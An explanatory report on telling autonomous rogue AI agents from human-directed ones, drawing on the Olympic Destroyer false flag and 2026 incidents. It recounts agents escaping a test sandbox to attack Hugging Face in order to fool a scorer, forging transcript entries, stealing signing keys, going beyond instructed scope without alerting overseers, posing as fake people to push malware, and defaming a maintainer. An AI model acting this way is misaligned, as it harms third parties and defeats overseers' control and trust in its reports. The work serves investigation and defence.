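In one cyber attribution case, analysts proved that somebody had planted a clue and showed how. On February 9, 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware attacked the Games' computers. It took down the Wi-Fi, display monitors and official website, and disabled ski lifts at a nearby resort. Security companies named it Olympic Destroyer.

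Analysts soon found clues pointing to several countries. The company Intezer found that the program shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group. Cisco Talos, a team of security researchers, replied that the Chinese tool was itself based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Other features resembled the work of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. The program looked for a file called evtchk.txt, much like the evtchk.bat that Lazarus had used in a bank robbery, and it overwrote only the beginning of large files, as a Lazarus program had done. Talos considered the file name a weak clue and the overwriting a stronger one, but noted that both had already been published, so the attackers could have copied them.

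Microsoft announced that the program contained a known attack method, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later. On February 14, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that so many conflicting similarities might be a sign of a false flag.

The most persuasive planted clue was the *Rich header*, a hidden block of data that Microsoft's tools write into most programs they build. It lists the tools used and how many parts each one produced, so it can help identify the setup used to build a program. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, reports that the header in the file-wiping part of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched those in known Lazarus files and matched no other file Kaspersky had, clean or malicious.

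Kaspersky's analysts had reasons for doubt. The sister of North Korea's leader was attending the ceremony, so an attack on it made little sense for North Korea. Lazarus also protected its programs with passwords of 30 or more characters, whereas this one used "123". The analysts therefore checked by hand whether the header fitted the program it came in, as a second Securelist post describes:

1. They decoded the header, which listed the tools of Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software.
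2. They examined the program itself. It contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist in the days of Visual Studio 6.
3. They compared it with the header that Visual Studio 2010 writes for almost identical code, and found a completely different list.

Somebody must have copied the header from a Lazarus file. The analysts also found a later version of the wiper whose header matched its code. This version no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting computers down, so the attackers had probably changed it in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

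The time stamp inside that later version indicates that it was created shortly after the attack on the resort, which supports this account. But ITPro's *False flags making it harder to find root of cybercrime* notes that criminals can easily change such stamps. The file was uploaded to a scanning service a few hours later on the same day. That upload time is better evidence because the service, rather than the attackers, recorded it.

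According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), the company found the match on February 13 and published its proof, which relied only on the files, on March 8, 27 days after the attack. In the meantime, CyberScoop covered a Washington Post story in which US intelligence officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said it had tried to frame North Korea. Formal charges came 32 months after the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names two officers who allegedly developed parts of the program. At the press conference, which Rev (2020) transcribed, a Justice Department official said the attempt to pin the attack on North Korea had failed.

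The header may not have fooled anybody for long. One Kaspersky post says the match felt like a false flag from the beginning, while the other calls the match a "big shock" that only some researchers doubted. Clues that were easier to fake misled other companies, though some of these may have been ordinary code sharing rather than planted evidence.

### Weighing a clue by what it costs to fake

Copying the header took little work once the attackers had a Lazarus file and some knowledge of Rich headers, which two researchers had presented at a conference in 2016. Making the header match the program would have taken much more, because they would have had to rebuild the program with Visual Studio 6 and leave out anything that needed newer tools. They copied the header without rebuilding the program, and the analysts found the mismatch.

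This suggests that a clue's weight should depend on what it would take to fake both the clue and everything that should match it, compared with what the faker stands to gain. The table applies this rule to signs of AI autonomy, with rough estimates of what it would take for a person to imitate an agent.

| Clue | Cheapest way to fake it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description, such as "I am a free AI" | Type it | Seconds |
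| Writing style | Paste in text from a chatbot | Minutes |
| Timing | Put the posts on a timer | An hour or so, once |
| Model fingerprint | Run the model in question | A subscription or a rented computer |
| Weeks of sensible behaviour around the clock | Hire people to work in shifts, or run an agent | Wages for people, model fees for an agent |
| Records held by third parties | Deceive, bribe or break into each record-keeper | High, with a risk of prosecution |

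A model fingerprint ranks fairly high in the table because the easiest way to imitate a model is to use one. It is therefore decent evidence that a model wrote something, but not that the model did so autonomously. Matching an unreleased model's fingerprint would be much harder.

Long-running activity is hard for a person to keep up alone, but an agent's owner can produce it with little effort. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into one piece of software, and nobody had to stay awake while it ran. Someone who wants to pass off a delegated agent as ownerless can match the first five rows of the table with almost no effort, because the agent really is an agent. Only the last row helps much in telling a delegated agent from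 an ownerless one.

Even a third party's record mixes what the record-keeper observed with what the customer said. The Olympic attackers controlled their program through a server in Argentina. A reseller in Bulgaria told Kaspersky that the buyer had purchased the server on October 10, 2017, gave the name Simon, and connected from an address in Norway. The date is reliable because the reseller made the sale, and a forger would need the reseller's help to change it. The buyer could have given a false name as easily as a true one. The connection from Norway was real, but the address belonged to a service that hides its customers' locations.

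### What happens when a clue becomes public

Researchers usually estimate a clue's likelihood ratio from agents and people who aren't trying to deceive them. That ratio can be far too high once impostors learn what analysts are looking for.

Suppose that a share *s* of rogue agents show some clue. Among all the other actors that an analyst might examine, a share *m* are impostors who want to look like rogue agents, and a share *f* of these impostors show the clue. The rest show it by accident with probability *b*. The likelihood ratio in favour of a rogue agent is then

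LR = *s* / [(1 − *m*) × *b* + *m* × *f*]

In a hypothetical example, 90% of rogue agents and 1% of ordinary actors show the clue. A fifth of the non-rogue actors are impostors. Before publication, the impostors don't know about the clue, so only 1% of them show it.

| Situation | Impostors' share of non-rogue actors (*m*) | Impostors who show the clue (*f*) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published the clue | 20% | 1% | 90 |
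| Published, and hard to fake | 20% | 5% | 50 |
| Published, and easy to fake | 20% | 90% | 4.8 |
| Published and easy to fake, with many impostors | 60% | 90% | 1.7 |

If every non-rogue actor were an impostor and copied the clue perfectly, the ratio would be 1 and the clue would be useless. The last row is probably more realistic than it looks, because impostors want to be noticed and so will make up a larger share of the sightings that reach an analyst than of accounts in general.

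The likelihood ratio can also fall below 1. If 5% of rogue agents announce that they are free, but 10% of other suspicious accounts do, the ratio is 0.5, and the announcement is slight evidence that an account is not a rogue agent. Capable agents can also read about a clue and stop showing it, which lowers *s*.

Several clues in this field have only just become public. Anyone who has read Li's study of Moltbook knows that activity at steady intervals is taken as a sign of autonomy, and can use a timer to imitate it. Anyone who has read *Say Shibboleth* can send a decoy's password back to it with the middle blanked out, as some harnesses do. Both clues are weaker evidence now that they have been published.

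Analysts could keep new clues secret, but then nobody else could check whether they work, and a mistaken method might stay in use for years. Kaspersky published its proof in full, which let other companies verify it but also showed future forgers that they need to match the header to the program. A better compromise may be to publish the kind of test but invent new details each time, since it is much harder for an impostor to prepare for a rule that a decoy's owner has just changed than for a known clue.

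An exposed forgery can also mislead. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus might have planted a flawed forgery of its own fingerprint so that analysts would rule it out. Kaspersky thought this unlikely, because attackers can't judge how clever the researchers will be and such a complicated plan could easily go wrong. A forged sign of autonomy suggests that a person is behind an act but doesn't prove it, because an admirer or promoter may have faked a screenshot of an agent that really is out of control.

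### Taking a real agent for a person or a hoax

In late July 2026, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed that a GitHub user called miraholt31 was offering a malicious update to a network scanning program. Demir posted a warning. miraholt31 insisted that the update was harmless, and a second user, who appeared to be a German engineer named Lena Brandt, agreed. Demir began to doubt himself but held firm, and the program's creator rejected the update.

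Both users were the Mythos 5 agent. In a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), Demir said he had suspected a human hacker "because it was clearly lying to me". He hadn't thought an AI could lie to real developers. A language model can easily lie, argue and invent a colleague, so these behaviours should be treated as weak evidence of a person.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing the agent. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had open internet access and were asked to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that faulty instructions had ruled out the intended solution, and that the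 agent continued its attack after being told its targets were real.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then read the agent's transcripts and shut down all the runs within an hour. Until then AISI did not know what the agent was doing, so the agent arguably qualified as rogue. Nothing visible on GitHub would have shown this. If AISI had missed the traffic or kept quiet about it, the incident would probably have been recorded as a failed attack by an unknown person, and Demir would still believe that he had caught a human attacker.

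An AI that poses as a person is not necessarily rogue, since a human may have directed it to do so. Trend Micro investigated a lone fraudster who, while promoting a crypto token, used scripts to make Google's Gemini play an American veteran.

People who remember earlier false alarms, such as the Moltbook screenshots, may well dismiss a true report. Kahn recalls another false alarm from 2017, when newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down chatbots because they had invented their own language. In fact, the researchers had only adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. When Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, drew attention to the MJ Rathbun attack, a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

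The reader was right that the prompt mattered, but a missing prompt doesn't show that a person gave the order. Calling an incident a hoax requires its own evidence, such as the original of a recycled screenshot. Without such evidence, the accurate label is "unresolved". There is no public case of a confirmed rogue agent that investigators had first dismissed as a hoax. This is weak reassurance, because people stop investigating once they decide something is a hoax.

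### "The AI did it" and "I was in charge"

Operators can also lie about who was responsible. They have a reason to blame the AI, because courts punish people for what their bots do. *Guy Who Made Millions by Creating AI Music Ouroboros Receives 18-Month Prison* (Pearl, 2026) describes the case of Michael Smith, who pleaded guilty after collecting millions of dollars in royalties by having bots listen to AI-generated songs. Someone whose agent had come up with such a scheme might say they never asked for it, and that could be true. Rathbun's operator made a similar claim, and nobody has yet proved such a claim false in a public case.

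The opposite lie is to claim that a person directed something an agent did on its own. A company whose agent had attacked a third party might call the attack an authorised test, and a hacker might take credit for something an agent did unprompted. No such case is publicly known either, though AISI could easily have lied this way by telling GitHub that the fake accounts were part of the security test it was already running.

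An operator can say "the AI did it" or "I was in charge" whether or not it is true, so either statement deserves about as much weight as a profile that reads "I am a free AI". Instructions written before the act are better evidence, provided that someone other than the operator has kept a dated copy. An order to attack among them would refute "the AI did it". If the complete record contains no such order, "I was in charge" becomes hard to believe. Messages selected by the operator settle neither question, because the order may be in one that was left out.

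## Tracing the operator and obtaining internal records

To find out whether a person ordered an agent's action, an investigator needs the instructions the agent was working from. These are usually on the operator's computer or in the logs of the company that supplied the model, so outsiders seldom have them.

Two cases from 2026 depended on internal records. OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts after agents broke into Hugging Face in July. When the MJ Rathbun account attacked a programmer in February, the public got only an anonymous statement.

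### Hugging Face, date by date

The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed it to an "autonomous AI agent system". The company's more than 17,000 recorded events suggested a harness built for security research, but the company didn't know which model was running in it or who owned it. It considered whether the model was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a downloadable one with no restrictions. Both explanations, which assumed an attacker who wanted to break in, were wrong.

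OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the agents were its own. It had been testing models with reduced refusals on a hacking benchmark, and they had escaped the test environment. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model that OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI had discovered this only the day before. OpenAI says in its later technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. On July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*,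 Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one.

A matching credential is good evidence but not quite proof, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public pages, where a second intruder could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. An intruder could have planted the server name to frame OpenAI, but would have had to plant evidence at both companies to fake all these matches, so a false flag is very unlikely.

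Outsiders took another five weeks to learn how many agents had taken part. Hugging Face still referred to "the agent" in its July 27 timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI revealed at a security conference on August 5 that its agents had been using a shared message board. On August 26, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published what they had found in OpenAI's records. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

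| Date | Account by | Who did it | How many agents | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent system; model and owner unknown | One system using many short-lived sandboxes | Unknown |
| July 21 | OpenAI | OpenAI models in an internal test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed one | Not stated | To get the test's solutions |
| July 27 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's agent | One | To steal the test's solutions |
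| August 26 | Wijk and colleagues | The unreleased model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | About 700 | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

Hugging Face probably saw one agent because the seven hundred agents shared their discoveries and used one outside machine as a base, so they left much the same trail as a single busy agent.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the motive. Hugging Face had inferred the motive partly from the only customer content the intruder accessed, five datasets that seemed connected with hacking benchmarks. The inference was reasonable, but the transcripts showed that the agents could already produce the answers. They were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, in case it rejected answers obtained in the wrong way.

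### What telemetry showed, and what it couldn't

Hugging Face reached its main conclusion, that an AI agent was responsible, without OpenAI's help, and it was correct. It recovered records of about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, or 2.7 a minute, day and night. One person couldn't have kept that up, though a team or a script could have. But the records also contained comments by the agent on its own progress, which ordinary scripts don't produce. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, calls these "agent monologues" in a comment published by SANS, a security training organisation.

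Other clues were ambiguous. Lee says responders couldn't tell scattered benchmark code apart from rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence), so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure. With hindsight, the code was a sign that somebody was running a test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud system, it requested only a simulation. That suggests the agent was avoiding damage, but a careful spy would also avoid it.

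Some of this telemetry came from agent logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the outside machine while it was fighting off the intrusion. Those logs made the detailed reconstruction possible, and an analyst who had only the victim's servers to examine would have known less.

Telemetry could not show that nobody had ordered the attack, because an agent told to attack Hugging Face and an agent that decided to do so to cheat on a test could send exactly the same requests. The evidence that distinguished the two was in OpenAI's records. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were instructed to use one specified weakness in a piece of test software and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew they were going beyond these instructions. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that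 called the attack "outside intended scope" and carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

However, the claim that nobody ordered it needs some qualification. OpenAI told the agents to hack something and had reduced their refusals so that they would. The agents also gave one another orders. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. A single transcript might therefore contain a plain instruction to join in, which an analyst who read only that transcript could easily mistake for an operator's order.

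The public still has to rely on the investigators' account of what the instructions said. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt the company gave the agents.

OpenAI's records also show what its staff knew, which helps show whether anyone was in control. On June 27 responders traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Axios reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. From the start of the attack until OpenAI began shutting the agents down on July 20, nobody effectively controlled them, and they were acting against their instructions. They were therefore rogue agents by the definition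 used here, although their operator could stop them as soon as it noticed.

### How far to trust the transcripts

A developer's logs are the best evidence available, but they can contain false entries. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries in which the recorded command was not the one that had run. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and they showed no sign of wanting to mislead human investigators. Every forgery the researchers found was a small experiment and easy to spot, but they admit that they may have missed subtler ones.

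If an agent can alter a log, the log deserves little more trust than the agent's own statements, so it helps to compare it with another record. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because some transcripts were incomplete, they could read only a little over 90% of the activity. This check is useful to any investigator who has to rely on records that a company has selected, but it can't detect activity missing from both records.

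The investigators' access was limited in several other ways:

- They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and could not search its systems themselves.
- OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance. The questions left out the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- They could not run the unreleased model that did most of the damage.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.
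- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they say that it removed nothing important without a note in the text.

The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected whether they could show what share of the agents had joined the intrusion. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nearly any agent in that set would look like an attacker, so the set could not show that share. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose by whether the agent had used the board. These gave a much better basis for a count.

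Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators found no case in which the model lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also disclose a conflict of interest. They took no payment, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

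The number of agents and the finding that OpenAI gave no order are probably reliable, because they rest on many transcripts and a separate record of the board. The account of the agents' motives is less certain, because it depends more on what they wrote about themselves and how another AI summarised it.

### MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator

Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib. In his first post on The Shamblog, on February 12, Shambaugh described the attacker as an AI agent "of unknown ownership". He had no access to its instructions, so he worked from GitHub's public record of its activity, which a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract.

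This work uncovered the 59-hour stretch of activity. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have shown where its operator lived, but decided that the pattern didn't help. The agent spent much of its time replying to other people, so its busy hours probably reflected when American programmers were awake.

He then appealed for the owner to come forward and prove it by sending him a unique key privately, then posting the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This is a good test of who controls an account now, but it can't show what that person told the agent a week earlier.

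The anonymous operator's statement, which The Shamblog published, describes a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, answer comments and blog often about its work. After that, the operator claims, they sent it little more than five- to ten-word replies, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack. (As printed, one sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly with a "not" missing.)

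The operator also published the agent's personality file, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The file also includes the rule "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information. It contains no instruction to attack anyone. It includes an invitation for the agent to edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

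Shambaugh's 75% estimate for an unprompted attack therefore covers two possibilities: the operator wrote a combative file, or the agent gradually made it combative. He does not estimate them separately. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest a person wrote them, while other lines read like a model's work.

Shambaugh gives several reasons for thinking that the agent wrote the attack itself. It researched extensively and wrote a series of long posts faster than a person could have. Its posts had the usual marks of AI prose and used straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement had misspellings and curly apostrophes. But the operator is anonymous, may have invented the personality file, and could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN crypto token an hour or two after the story spread, which is a possible motive for staging the attack,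 although Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely to blame.

Much of this evidence comes from the same source. Shambaugh notes that the personality file in the operator's statement matches one the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could publish on the agent's blog, so one person could have written both. The operator could also have written the agent's comments that its operator had corrected it only after the attack. GitHub's timestamps are the main evidence that didn't depend on the operator's honesty, and they don't cover private messages.

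People who retold the story often left out the uncertainty. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* says that Shambaugh believes the operator, but doesn't mention that he gave a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) is more careful and includes the word "Allegedly" in its title for the case.

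### Would the prompts settle it?

Daniel Feenberg, a reader of Schneier's post, wanted to see the prompt before anyone called Rathbun autonomous. Before the operator came forward, Gizmodo tried to infer the prompt from the agent's blog in *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*. An earlier post on the blog was an unfilled template, with lines such as "Today I learned about [topic]". Gizmodo concluded that somebody had directed the agent to churn out hyperbolic posts.

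The operator later confirmed half of this, since the agent did have standing orders to blog. But an order to blog isn't an order to attack a maintainer, and the template is no evidence that the operator gave an order to attack. Feenberg's objection is strong against anyone who claims to be certain, but weaker against an estimate like Shambaugh's, which already allows for an order that nobody has seen.

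What an agent does over several days may depend on a personality file, the operator's messages, its own notes and anything it has read online, so "the prompt" is also a misleading phrase. If the agent can edit the personality file, an investigator needs every dated version to find out who added a line. Shambaugh asked for this version history.

*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that OpenClaw, the harness Rathbun ran on, stores all its data on the user's own machine, with no central server. Rathbun's records were therefore kept on its operator's machine and may still be there, but no company behind OpenClaw could hand them over. The operator could, but an operator with something to hide could edit them first.

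The remaining source of records is the model providers. The operator had rotated between several so that none would see everything, but this may have hidden less than it seems, because a language model keeps no memory between calls and the harness has to send it the relevant instructions and recent messages every time. The log of the call that produced the attack should therefore contain the personality file as it stood at that moment and any recent order from the operator. Each provider could use GitHub's timestamps to search for that call. However, the call might not have included an older order, and providers often delete such logs within weeks.

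Even a complete record of the prompts may not explain the agent's action. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, says that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack. A log without an order to attack would show that nobody had asked for it in that conversation, but not why the model retaliated instead of moving on to the next bug.

### When the provider finds people in charge

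A provider's logs can also show that people directed an attack that appeared autonomous. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. It estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in.

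A victim would have seen mostly the AI's part and might well have called the attack autonomous. Anthropic could see the prompts, so it could tell that a person had delegated the work to the agents. The percentage of work done by AI is of little use for telling delegated agents from those acting on their own initiative, because an agent could do 99% of the work in an intrusion that a person ordered, or a much smaller share in one it started itself.

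Critics doubted the estimate. Anthropic gave little detail about how it had divided up the work, and it did not publish technical traces that other defenders could look for in their logs. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic admitted that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. The company also stood to gain from the report, which made its model look capable and its monitoring look effective.

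The Hugging Face intrusion has since shown that agents can carry out a long attack without human help, so Tentler's doubt about what models can do now looks mistaken. The doubt about the evidence is still reasonable, because outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure. It is easier to show that people were in charge, since a few prompts naming targets would be enough. Anthropic's logs are much weaker evidence that those people worked for China, because a customer account doesn't show who employs the customer.

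Investigators can sometimes get similar evidence without a provider's help. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a campaign of about seven weeks against nine Mexican government targets. Gambit, a security company, recovered the attacker's materials and concluded that a single operator had used two AI platforms. The logs from either platform alone might not have shown the whole campaign.

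### Five places to ask

An investigator can work back from a suspicious account towards its operator in five steps. Logs expire, so it is worth asking every record-keeper to preserve them before arguing about who may see them. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep Rathbun's account online for this reason.

1. **Accounts.** The platform can say who registered an account, from what address, and whether other accounts share its details.
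2. **Hosting.** The company that owns the machine can say who rented it and whether that customer seems to have been hacked.
3. **Payment.** A bank or payment company can name a cardholder.
4. **Model provider.** The company that runs the model can search its logs for calls that match the act, and see the instructions that came with them.
5. **Developer.** The company that trained the model can say whether it was running the model itself, in training or in a test, and what its staff had asked for.

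An outsider can request all of this, but the companies will usually refuse to name a customer without a court order or a police request. Many will check their own records if someone sends them exact times and account names.

The two cases show how differently the steps can turn out.

| Step | Hugging Face | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Exposed credentials belonging to ordinary users | The agent's own GitHub account |
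| Hosting | A customer's unprotected application on the cloud service Modal | A virtual machine that the operator set up |
| Payment | No sign that the agents paid for anything | Presumably bills from several model companies |
| Model provider | OpenAI | Several companies, each with part of the history |
| Developer | OpenAI, which had run the agents itself | Probably little to add |

At Hugging Face, the first two steps led to bystanders. The agents logged in with other people's credentials, worked from a Modal customer's machine and stored files in a third party's account. An investigator who stopped there could have accused any of these people. Forlini noted at the time that Hugging Face had to correct its own report to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. The last two steps both led to OpenAI, which had to find the evidence in its own systems before it could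 recognise that it was responsible. If OpenAI hadn't asked for those credentials to be cancelled, the two investigations might have stayed separate for much longer.

In the Rathbun case, an ordinary person had set everything up, so the trail probably led to the operator at every step except the last. Nobody with the power to demand the records seems to have followed it. The agent had published an insulting blog post rather than stolen data, so the police had much less reason to get involved.

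### Identifiers and signed requests

Tracing would be much quicker if agents carried identification. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls for rules that would identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and require platforms to enforce both. The simplest identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its messages, but a signature is harder to fake, since anyone can type or omit a label.

Engineers have proposed a standard for this called Web Bot Auth, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites in a similar way. It works as follows:

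1. The company behind an agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, including the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site looks up the published key and checks that it matches the signature.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds that company's secret key. Nobody can reuse the signature on another site or after it expires. The signature does not show which customer sent the agent, whether a model chose the action, or whether the customer wanted that action, but the company can look up the customer and the logs.

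A missing signature is very weak evidence that a visitor is a rogue agent. Suppose a site has 9,000 human visitors and 1,000 agents, five of which are rogue. If 800 of the harmless agents sign their requests and none of the rogue ones do, 9,200 visitors remain unsigned, and the rogue share rises only from 0.05% of all visitors to 0.054% of unsigned ones. Signatures help more if the site can first separate agents from people by other means, because rogue agents make up 2.5% of the 200 unsigned agents, compared with 0.5% of all agents. Even then, most unsigned agents would belong to operators who haven't adopted the standard or who value their privacy.

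Rathbun's operator tried to keep any one company from seeing all of the agent's activity, and so would probably not have joined a voluntary register. Platforms could refuse unsigned agents, but an operator could then have the agent post through an account presented as a person's.

The known cases of rogue agents suggest that identifiers could be quite good at catching accidents by responsible operators, even though they would miss criminals and agents with no operator left. OpenAI and AISI both lost track of what their agents were doing, and both are the sort of operators that would sign their agents' requests. If every request from the fake GitHub accounts in AISI's test had carried a signature, GitHub could have called AISI on the first day.

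Signing requests only works if the signature is attached at a point the agent can't bypass. OpenAI's agents left their test environment through a package service not intended for that purpose, and attacked from a third party's machine. A system that signed requests only at the approved exit would not have signed any of theirs.

The agents also stole the signing key for that package service and used it to forge administrator passes, which the service accepted. If an agent stole a company's web-signing key, sites would attribute the agent's requests to that company, even if the company had no connection to it.

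## Combining the evidence into a verdict

By the end of an investigation, an analyst usually has several clues of uneven strength and no record that settles the matter. Judging them by feel is risky, because rogue agents are rare among suspicious sightings, and people tend to forget this when the clues look striking. A calculation still depends on guesses, but other people can see them and argue with them. It has six steps:

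1. List the rival explanations, including "something else".
2. Estimate the base rate of each explanation among sightings of this kind.
3. Estimate how probable each clue is under each explanation, allowing for people who fake it.
4. Check whether any clues share a cause or a source, and treat those that do as one clue.
5. Multiply each base rate by the probability of the clues, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.
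6. Report every probability, and record the case as "undetermined" if none is high enough for the purpose.

An agent's statements about itself go into step 3 like any other clue. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, treats such statements as artifacts that need explaining, not as testimony.

The verdict "undetermined" has a precedent in forensics. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces that OpenClaw leaves on its owner's computer. They suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. Even an investigator with access to the whole disk may need the last category. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited its checklist instead, so a missing job doesn't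 show that nobody asked for a reminder.

### An illustrative case

Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 suspicious sightings are rogue agents. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) The odds that a new sighting is one are 5 to 995 before anyone looks at the evidence. The account in question shows three clues:

- It is active at all hours, which is 3 times more probable for a rogue agent than for anything else.
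- It changes its plan sensibly when a decoy's rules change, which is 10 times more probable.
- It answers messages within seconds, which is 5 times more probable.

If the clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

3 × 10 × 5 = 150

odds = (5 ÷ 995) × 150 = 0.754

probability = 0.754 ÷ (1 + 0.754) = 43%

So even with a combined ratio of 150, the account is more likely than not to be something else.

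But the clues probably aren't independent, because software on a machine that runs around the clock would be active at all hours and would also answer quickly. Suppose that 30% of the other suspicious accounts are active at all hours and 15% answer within seconds. If these habits were unrelated, 4.5% of the accounts would have both, but because they share a cause, 11% do. Among rogue agents, 90% are active at all hours, 75% answer within seconds and 66% do both. The two clues together therefore have a likelihood ratio of 66 ÷ 11 = 6, not the 15 obtained by treating them as independent. The combined ratio falls to 60 and the probability to 23%.

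In general, an analyst should work out a clue's ratio among accounts that already show the earlier clues:

LR(all hours and fast replies) = LR(all hours) × LR(fast replies, given all hours) = 3 × 2 = 6

Reports often list related clues side by side. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* cites the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity as confirmation of how much of the work AI did. One fast program could produce all three, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone. Clues can also come from the same source, which was true of much of the evidence about MJ Rathbun.

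A new kind of record is usually more useful than another measurement of timing. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe how US investigators traced Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into government networks that came to light in 1998, by combining digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources. The investigators also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. A hacker who forged a log file could hardly have forged those images too.

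### Where could a base rate come from?

The answer depends on the base rate at least as much as on the clues.

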